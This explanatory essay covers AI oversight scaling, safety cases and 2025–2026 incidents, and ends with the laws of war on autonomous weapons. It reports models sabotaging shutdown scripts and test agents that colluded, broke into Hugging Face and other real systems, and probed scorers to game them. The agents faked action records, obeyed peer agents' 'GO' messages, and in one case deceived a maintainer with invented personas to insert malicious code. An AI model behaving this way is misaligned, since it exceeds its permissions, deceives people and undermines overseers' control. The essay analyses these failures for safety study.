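Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They set up four games between a "Guard", the overseer, and a usually stronger "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They used Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven. They rated each model in both roles and, for each role, fitted a line relating skill to general ability. From these lines they estimated the Guard's chance of success against a model 400 points above it in general ability.

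| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

Overseers seem to do best at debate, but a judge who guesses will be right about half the time. Overseers usually lose the other three games. Smarter judges did better at debate, but smarter debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers benefited more from extra intelligence, though mainly because their altered programs were more likely to work, not because the flaws were harder to spot.

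These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of ten checks succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 per cent. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help when the game favours the overseer, but a single step is best when it favours the other side.

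They also proposed a way to describe the risk over time. If each round of oversight fails with probability p, and any failure means losing control permanently, the time until the chance of still having control falls to a half is

t = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p),

where τ is the time between rounds. With one round a year and a 10 per cent risk of failure, this is about six and a half years. With a 1 per cent risk it is about 69 years.

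The games are a poor basis for predicting actual failure rates. The researchers told the models to deceive, and the escape existed only in a story. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, which is an imperfect measure. Developers could also keep the gap much smaller than 400 points and combine oversight with other safeguards. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that clever procedures can make up for an overseer's large disadvantage. The limits for aircraft and reactors that Engels and colleagues cite are thousands of times lower than a 10 per cent failure rate, although the units differ.

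### Safety cases

A safety case combines the layers in a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers might argue, for example, that a model lacks the skills to cause a disaster, or that it has them but its safeguards would stop it. Writing the argument down lets outsiders challenge each step. Dalrymple and colleagues want the burden of proof to fall on developers once a system is dangerous enough.

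Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-argument to one of its central assumptions, that ordinary human oversight would force a misaligned model to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans before it could cause severe harm. According to the counter-argument, DeepMind described that oversight only in general terms and did not show that it worked.

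Oversight designed for employees may also work less well on AI, which acts faster than people and can produce more than they can read. Many copies of a model may fail in the same way at once. Reviewers tend to trust automated systems too much and to stop paying attention after many false alarms. If AI helps write the software that monitors later AI, flaws in the earlier AI can weaken that monitoring.

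Safety cases based on oversight by other models have a similar problem. Elasky and colleagues point to a proposed case in which developers use debate to train honest systems. The case requires, among other things, that debate reliably signal which answers are right, but in Elasky and colleagues' own experiments it did so only under certain conditions. A safety case is therefore no stronger than its weakest necessary premise, and it needs revising whenever a new model or a change in working practice undermines a necessary premise.

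### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this work will have most of the time it needs. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations and regulators demand evidence of reliability first.

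In their view, people keep control through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, and more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. They doubt that a machine would cause a catastrophe by taking a harmless order too literally, because a system that misunderstood instructions that badly would fail at small tasks, and nobody would give it important ones. They also argue that competition does not always reward recklessness, since self-driving car companies with better safety records have tended to do better.

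The argument about literalness works well against a system that behaves badly from the start, but it is weaker against one that behaves well until it has more power, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Slow adoption would limit that power for a while. Luuk's simulations support Narayanan and Kapoor to the extent that progress depends on physical experiments, which intelligence cannot speed up.

Critics reply that competition and AI-driven research could remove the time that slow adoption would provide. AI companies can use their products to build better ones without waiting for society to adopt them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the danger as an "oversight gap" between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving people better monitoring tools, or widen it by increasing the amount of work to check. Even a company able to provide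 enough oversight may decide against it because of the cost or delay.

METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic and ARIA's change of course both support the critics, but neither shows that hospitals, banks or armies will hand over important decisions to AI at the same speed. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about those institutions and still be wrong about the laboratories that build the models, where adoption takes little time and the same companies set the pace and carry out most of the checks.

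## What tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about control

Before releasing a model, AI companies test what it could do in the wrong hands. In several of these tests in the summer of 2026, agents that were supposed to attack practice targets went after real organisations, and the testers noticed days or months later. In 2025, researchers had argued over experiments in which some models prevented their own shutdown.

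An engineer can trace each of these events to a fixable cause, but someone who believes that capable AI is inherently uncontrollable can see the same events as early symptoms. Because a single failure fits both views, it is more useful to look at whether failures return in new forms after developers have fixed the known causes.

### Models that prevented their own shutdown

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had language models work through a series of simple problems, fetching each one with a command. According to Thorstad, the models learned partway through that using the command again would run a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting shutdown if it went on to answer later problems.

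In the first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one, although the instructions explicitly told the models to allow it. Schlatter and colleagues later tested thirteen models with many different wordings of the instructions. In the worst case, a model sabotaged the shutdown script in 97 per cent of runs, while others hardly ever did.

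Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions conflicted. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them finishing, without being told which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues then made their own wording clearer. Resistance fell, but some models still interfered with the shutdown. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their standing rules there.

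Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. He also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to catastrophe. The experiment supports only the first claim, because a model that avoids a shutdown to finish some arithmetic has no indication that continuing will hurt anyone.

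Later tests removed some of the ambiguity. In the ShutdownMod study, models could verify that a request was genuine, but they still failed to comply with a small share of requests. These failures may be ordinary unreliability that more training will reduce, or a weak form of the resistance that instrumental convergence predicts. Researchers could find out by keeping the request clear and verified while raising the value of the unfinished task. If resistance rises with that value, or with the model's ability, unclear instructions cannot be the main explanation.

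### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

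OpenAI found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's data sets, taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator control of a group of machines within them on 19 July. OpenAI reported that its customers' data was not affected.

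#### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents, while about 30 were mostly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not check the classifications in detail.

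The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One dismissed the problem with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person). METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

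Some agents treated messages from other agents as permission to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it recognised it was about to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if somebody had authorised it.

The record partly supports the argument that capable AI would seek power. The agents gathered access and credentials well beyond their immediate needs, and 66 of the 100 that METR examined showed a broad interest in doing so. They showed much less interest in self-preservation, repeatedly agreeing to experiments that could end their runs because the results would help others. A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that the agents were protecting a shared goal, which did not depend on any one of them. The agents wanted control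 over computers to pass a test, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they wanted control over people.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained faked records of what an agent had done, all of them small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. It could not be sure, because the transcripts were too long for people to read and it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important was left out without a note in the text.

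#### How OpenAI found out

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

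Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected the two cases the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. The staff who handled the June alert had evidence and could have recommended stopping the run, but they did not understand what the evidence meant, and that understanding is one of the conditions for effective human oversight.

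Once OpenAI understood the problem, it was able to stop the models. It halted the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July had stopped all use of the research model. It then found another version from the same family still running and closed it on 29 July. Meanwhile, agents running on a different internal model had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. A shutdown can therefore miss copies that the company doesn't know are running, and a new model may continue what an old one started.

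#### A fault that OpenAI can fix, or one that training will keep producing

OpenAI listed several causes. The test contained impossible tasks, some agents could work on them for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and several safeguards were off. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses around its public models can reduce a model's tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

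OpenAI produced these findings itself, with hindsight, after using its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors. METR did not assess the safeguards. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, by a crude calculation, and it matters less when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

The evidence from training is harder to dismiss as a one-off. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems they were supposed to leave alone. Training rewarded some of this probing, which reinforced it. Serious cases of forbidden communication between agents also increased. OpenAI tries to remove faulty tasks from training, but says the scale makes it hard to ensure that agents can solve every task in the intended way. It had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other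 agents. These qualities are useful in a product but were also essential to the attack, so removing faulty tasks may not be enough.

OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. METR had called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted them to determine, among other things, whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies address its causes.

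The most informative test would give impossible tasks, quite unlike those in ExploitGym, to a more capable model that has had the new training. It would run in an enclosed copy of the internet, without the product safeguards. If the model reliably stopped and reported the problem, OpenAI would have good evidence that it had fixed the fault. If the model stopped cheating at cyber tasks but found new ways to cheat at others, the critics would have a stronger case.

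### Pausing the training of new models

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI said the work on safeguards had come at significant cost and delayed its research. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning during all such training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

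The pause is evidence that competition has not yet made it impossible for developers to stop. It is weaker evidence that they will stop in time, because it came after the break-in and some runs had continued after earlier warnings. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A pause before any harm had occurred, while a rival was ahead, would be stronger evidence that developers can restrain themselves, as would a restart that depended on evidence outsiders could check.

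The 30-minute rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June. Whether it works depends on how often alarms are false. OpenAI aims to eventually have a system that shuts down dangerous activity by itself.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three break-ins. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that these involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The earliest dated from April.

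In each case the model had to complete a "capture-the-flag" exercise, breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of data. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the instructions described the environment as simulated, with no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the environment was in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, entered the real systems of three organisations.

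A human tester with the same instructions might have made the same mistake, so this case looks more like a fixable fault than the attack on Hugging Face does. What the models did once they had evidence that the targets were real matters more. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that each of the three responded differently. Anthropic could measure this by giving models gradually stronger signs that a supposedly fictional target is real and recording when each one stops. If newer models stop sooner, training is improving the behaviour, but if they recognise the signs sooner and still carry on, the problem is getting worse.

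Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate does not measure how often a model would enter a real system if it could, because many of the runs may never have had a connection. Anthropic also says the models had their safety training but lacked the misuse filters and monitoring that protect its products.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. To find out the most the models could do, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35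 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

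A badly designed test is again part of the explanation. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent think it could not succeed within the rules, and nobody had told it not to contact outsiders. But AISI also saw this behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that believes the maintainer is a character in an exercise has made a factual mistake, while one that knows the maintainer is real is willing to deceive a person to finish a task. AISI could repeat the runs in an enclosed copy of the internet, with solvable tasks, a clear ban on contacting people and convincing evidence that the people are real. If the deception stopped, better instructions would be enough to fix this case. If it continued, the models' training would have failed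 to teach them a very important limit.

### Why the testers noticed late

| Tester | First known incident | What led to discovery | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May | Alert about its own systems on 19 July | From 19 July |
| Anthropic | April | Review of old records from 23 July | 23 July |
| AISI | 25 July | Alert about unusual data traffic on 28 July | 28 July |

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. All three testers acted quickly once they knew, but none had its strongest monitoring in place during the tests. To measure a model's full abilities, they had also weakened several protections at once, so those protections could not back each other up. Most of the protections that did work belonged to other parties. Hugging Face cut off the attackers itself, and a software maintainer rejected the malicious code.

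This gap in monitoring is easier to close than a gap in understanding. OpenAI's models wrote down much of what they were planning in readable text, and the monitors flagged the behaviour when the company ran them afterwards. But a future model could learn to plan without writing its plans down, or write misleading ones. OpenAI tries not to train on this text, because penalising bad plans could teach a model to hide them.

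### How the rival positions fare

The incidents do not bear on the theorems about undecidable questions, because the staff failed to predict the agents after misreading alerts and with the monitors off, not because of the halting problem. The incidents do weaken one reply to the containment proof, which is that a developer can let an agent run any code in a closed environment that offers no harmful actions. OpenAI believed that it had such an environment. The reply is still correct in principle, but developers who rely on it now need evidence that the model cannot break out of the environment.

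Yampolskiy expects the decisive failure to leave no chance to learn from it. Developers were able to learn from these failures, and have changed their training and monitoring as a result. He could answer that he was talking about a superintelligence, which these systems are not. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack came closer to Yampolskiy's view in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

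Yudkowsky and Soares can point to a model that became dangerous because its training rewarded getting things done. They also fear that a system will behave well in training and badly later, when it has new options. But in this case the misbehaviour was already growing during training. OpenAI could have seen it then, and later did. Developers can work on cheating they can see, but the next model may be better at hiding it.

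Thorstad's expectation that broader training will make errors in learned goals rarer and milder now looks weaker, because OpenAI says that its models' ways of cheating have become more complex as the models have become more capable. His narrower argument has held up better. The agents broke into companies and lied to a stranger to pass tests, but some still refused to take part or limited what they would do. Being willing to do such things to pass a test is also very different from being willing to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

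The incidents affected organisations outside the laboratory, namely Hugging Face and the three that Anthropic's models entered. Narayanan and Kapoor can note that all of the incidents happened during laboratory tests with the usual protections off, and AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But slow adoption by hospitals and banks does little to protect them from a system that a developer is still testing.

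Designs that make a machine defer to people when it is unsure assume that it has someone to ask, and the incidents also show that this is not always true. One agent that came across evidence of the break-in considered notifying somebody, then noted that it had no user to tell. METR found that agents in this position did not look for another way to report. Developers could give every agent a working channel to a person who can stop the run. Control would improve considerably if agents used that channel in tests like these, even when other agents urged them to carry on.

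## How the laws of war apply to an attack that uses AI

The organisations that ran the cyber tests of 2026 misjudged what their agents would do and which systems the agents could reach. A commander who launches a weapon that picks its own targets must make similar predictions, and a mistake can kill people within minutes. International humanitarian law (IHL) has no special rules for AI, but its general rules cover attacks with any weapon, and most of them depend on what the attacker could expect to happen.

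Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. A classifier, a program trained on many examples to label what a picture shows, checks images from the aircraft's camera for military vehicles. When it flags one, the munition dives and explodes. A commander chose the area and the launch time, but nobody approves the strike on the individual vehicle, so the munition is an autonomous weapon system.

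### The rules and the states they bind

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign.

These states must still follow customary international law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published a numbered list of customary rules that closely match the Protocol. The list is the ICRC's reading of state practice, and governments dispute parts of it, but the basic rules on attacks are widely accepted. Most of these basic rules also apply in civil wars, which the Protocol generally does not cover.

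| Subject | Additional Protocol I | Customary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | 1 and 6–10 |
| Indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) | 11–13 |
| Proportionality | Article 51(5)(b) | 14 |
| Precautions | Article 57 | 15–21 |
| Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature | Article 51(4)(b) and (c), on attacks that use them | 71 |

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A soldier who fires a rifle decides and attacks at almost the same moment, but a loitering munition may strike long after its launch. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can make a legal assessment after that. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree. If the ICRC is right, the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the munition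 might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

### Distinction

Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

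A tank normally qualifies as a military objective by its nature. A hill may qualify by its location, a hotel by its use if troops are staying there, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it. The munition's classifier only measures how closely an image resembles the examples it learned from, so it does not test any of these conditions.

Appearance is a fairly good guide to whether a tank is a military target, because tanks look unlike civilian vehicles and stay military from one hour to the next. It is a poor guide for an ordinary truck or bus, which can change use without looking any different. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian work before the weapon strikes.

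An attack can also be unlawful when the classifier identifies the vehicle correctly. A military ambulance is a military vehicle, but the law protects it while it is doing medical work. The crew of a damaged armoured car may be climbing out with their hands raised, and Article 41 prohibits attacking people who clearly express an intention to surrender.

If there is doubt whether something normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, is serving the enemy, Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Article 50(1) likewise requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. A classifier typically produces a score, and its developers choose the score at which it flags a vehicle as a target. The Protocol does not specify which scores amount to doubt, so choosing the cut-off is partly a legal decision, even if an engineer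 makes it.

### A 95 per cent classifier on an ordinary road

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the search area and 20 of them are military. The classifier finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 civilian ones, so it flags 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones. Only 19 of the 68 flagged vehicles, or 28 per cent, are lawful targets. If the vehicles arrived in random order, a munition that struck the first one flagged would have a 72 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

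The result looks wrong at first because 95 per cent sounds reliable. But civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more targets than a high success rate among the military vehicles. The same classifier performs very differently in other traffic:

| Traffic in the search area | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of targets that are military |
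|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 980 civilian | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 military, 4,980 civilian, as people flee a town | 19 | 249 | 7% |
| 500 military, 500 civilian, near the front | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20 military, no civilian | 19 | 0 | 100% |

A commander who knows only the accuracy figure cannot tell which row describes the attack. The commander also needs to know who uses the road at that hour and whether people are likely to flee along it before the munition runs out of fuel.

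The commander also needs to know whether the error rates still hold in the conditions of the attack. Developers measure them on test images, and the ICRC notes that the time of day, the weather and enemy deception can affect how well sensors and software work. An average can also hide large differences between types of vehicle. If 140 of the 980 civilian vehicles are utility trucks, an average error rate of 5 per cent could mean 29 per cent for the trucks and 1 per cent for everything else. Farmers who drive the same trucks as the enemy would then be in much greater danger than the average suggests. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) warns that biased systems may lead to civilians and civilian objects being seen as threats, or not being seen at all.

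Accuracy also combines two errors with very different legal consequences. Striking a civilian vehicle may break a rule, but missing a military one does not. A program that flagged nothing would be useless, yet it would be 98 per cent accurate because it would be right about 980 of the 1,000 vehicles.

Two programs that each classify the same 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, could both be 99 per cent accurate and still differ greatly in law. One finds only ten of the military vehicles and flags no civilian ones. The other finds all 20 but also flags ten civilian vehicles, so a third of the vehicles it flags are unlawful targets.

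Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to judge what that attack may be expected to do. A classifier's accuracy figure is evidence for that judgement, but it measures how the classifier performed in a test and doesn't account for where and when the attack will happen or what traffic will be nearby.

### Indiscriminate attacks

Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that are likely to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. These are attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Article 51(5)(a) also prohibits bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single objective. A commander who set a whole town as the search area because a few military trucks were somewhere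 in it would risk breaking this rule.

The ICRC discusses a case very similar to the munition on the road. In its view, activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or does not know what else might trigger the weapon. By this standard, an attack that would probably hit 49 civilian vehicles for every 19 military ones is clearly indiscriminate.

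The cases in between are harder. Classifiers, pilots and gunners all make errors, so a rule against any foreseeable error would prohibit almost all attacks. The Protocol does not set an acceptable error rate. At 95 per cent, the munition near the front still hits one civilian vehicle for every 19 military ones, and lawyers could disagree about whether a commander who expects this has directed the attack at military objectives. The commander could avoid the dispute by choosing an area that civilians have left.

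### Proportionality

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This assessment depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on how the attack turned out. The ICRC counts indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, however far away or late it occurs.

Suppose the classifier correctly flags a military truck that has stopped beside a queue outside a bakery. The strike might be lawful if the truck were alone on an empty road, but the commander did not know at launch where the truck would be. An empty supply truck is also a less valuable target than one carrying ammunition to a battle. Developers could program the munition not to strike when it detects more than a set number of people nearby. A single limit would have to be low enough for the least valuable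 truck, because the commander cannot predict which truck the munition will find.

States have long disagreed about how widely to measure an attack's military advantage. Several, including Britain, France and Germany, assess it for the attack as a whole. The ICRC replies that such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits. It accepts that a commander who sends munitions against several radars to break an air-defence system may judge each strike in light of that aim. If strikes have no such connection, the commander must weigh each one separately. An army that sent out munitions to hunt trucks for a week could not justify civilian harm from a strike on Tuesday by the success of another on Friday.

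Incidental harm normally means harm done in striking a military objective, and a munition that dives on a family car has not struck one. The 49 civilian vehicles therefore do not fit the usual meaning of incidental damage that can be weighed against the 19 military ones. Even if foreseeable errors did count as incidental harm, it would be very hard to justify destroying 49 civilian vehicles with people inside in order to destroy 19 military trucks.

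### Precautions and the duty to cancel

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Before an attack, its planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

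Checking the classifier's flags is one such precaution. A person who rejected nine in ten of its wrong flags and kept all the correct ones would leave 19 military vehicles and about five civilian ones, so about four in five targets would be lawful. A person who approved every flag would leave that share at 28 per cent. Requiring a person to click a button to approve each flag is therefore not a precaution unless the person checks the flag first.

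When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least. If the trucks return each night to a depot outside town, attacking them there may be the only lawful choice. Attackers must also warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. A civilian driver who ignores a warning to stay off the road does not become a lawful target. The attacker still has these duties if the enemy breaks the rules, for example by hiding its trucks among civilian ones.

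Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An operator watching live video can call off the attack if a school bus comes into view. If nobody is watching, a literal reader could argue that nothing ever becomes apparent and the duty never arises.

The ICRC rejects that argument, saying that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a munition with a video link was available, the duty to choose weapons that minimise harm may require the commander to use it. The ICRC also says that people must be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation or, failing that, the weapon must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. The Protocol does not state these design requirements,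 and the ICRC infers them from the duty to cancel. The inference is strong where the technology is available and the link works, but weaker where the enemy is jamming every signal and no better weapon exists. Even then, the commander must decide whether to launch at all.

### Weapons whose effects nobody can limit

Customary law also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that their users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. A contagious disease is the clearest example, because its user cannot control who catches it. This rule concerns a weapon's normal or expected uses, whereas the rule on indiscriminate attacks concerns how someone uses a weapon on a particular occasion.

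The ICRC argues that some AI weapons already fall under this prohibition. It says that using a weapon amounts to "blind firing" if users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. It is most concerned about weapons that keep learning after launch, and about swarms whose members interact in ways nobody programmed.

The claim is too broad if it covers every system with some unpredictability. HCSS's *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025) notes that AI based on machine learning is inherently unpredictable to a degree. Artillery is too. Gunners cannot say exactly where one shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter and can aim far enough from civilians to allow for it.

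It may also be possible to forecast a system's effects without being able to explain its behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) points out that developers cannot always say why a neural network acts as it does. They may still have measured its error rates thoroughly in the conditions where an army will use it. The prohibition is about directing a weapon and limiting its effects, and reliable measurements can help with both.

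Limits can also come from outside the software. Suppose a munition has fuel for 20 minutes, and its users release it only over open sea where every vessel is an enemy warship. Its effects are limited even if nobody can predict which ship it will choose. A weapon designed only for such uses might pass the test, but a munition designed for towns would fail it with the same software.

This defence works only if the limits hold. OpenAI wrongly believed that its agents were working in a closed environment, and an enemy can interfere with a weapon's navigation or communications. If a weapon could change its own search area, or if nobody could say whether it would stay inside that area, the outside limit would be gone too. The claim that unpredictable AI is already unlawful is therefore correct for a weapon that nobody can confine and whose strikes nobody can forecast well enough.

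A commander gains little from the narrower reading, because launching a lawful weapon without knowing what will trigger it is still an indiscriminate attack. The choice of reading matters mostly before a war, when states decide which weapons to acquire and must review them under Article 36. According to the ICRC, the draft that the CCW expert group considered in August 2026 used similar terms and would ban using a weapon where its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires.

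### Which judgements a machine may make

Some questions in these rules are about physical facts, such as what type of vehicle something is, how many people are near it or whether it is inside a hospital compound. Others require evaluation in context. These include whether an object makes an effective contribution, whether destroying it offers a definite advantage, whether civilian harm would be excessive and whether a precaution is feasible.

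Context matters especially when judging whether a person may be attacked. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them remains protected, while one who is helping the enemy is taking a direct part in the fighting and may be attacked, though their movements could be identical. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

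The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's part in it is good enough. It notes that the Protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and that a person's status can change within seconds. No list of cases written in advance could cover every way a wounded soldier might behave.

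Supporters of a larger role for machines can answer that the Protocol places duties on people without specifying which tools they may use. Commanders already rely on radar to identify aircraft and on software to estimate blast damage. A classifier might recognise a tank at night more reliably than a frightened soldier would. A munition that checks the scene just before impact has newer information than its commander had at launch. If such a check would protect civilians, the duty to do everything feasible might require it.

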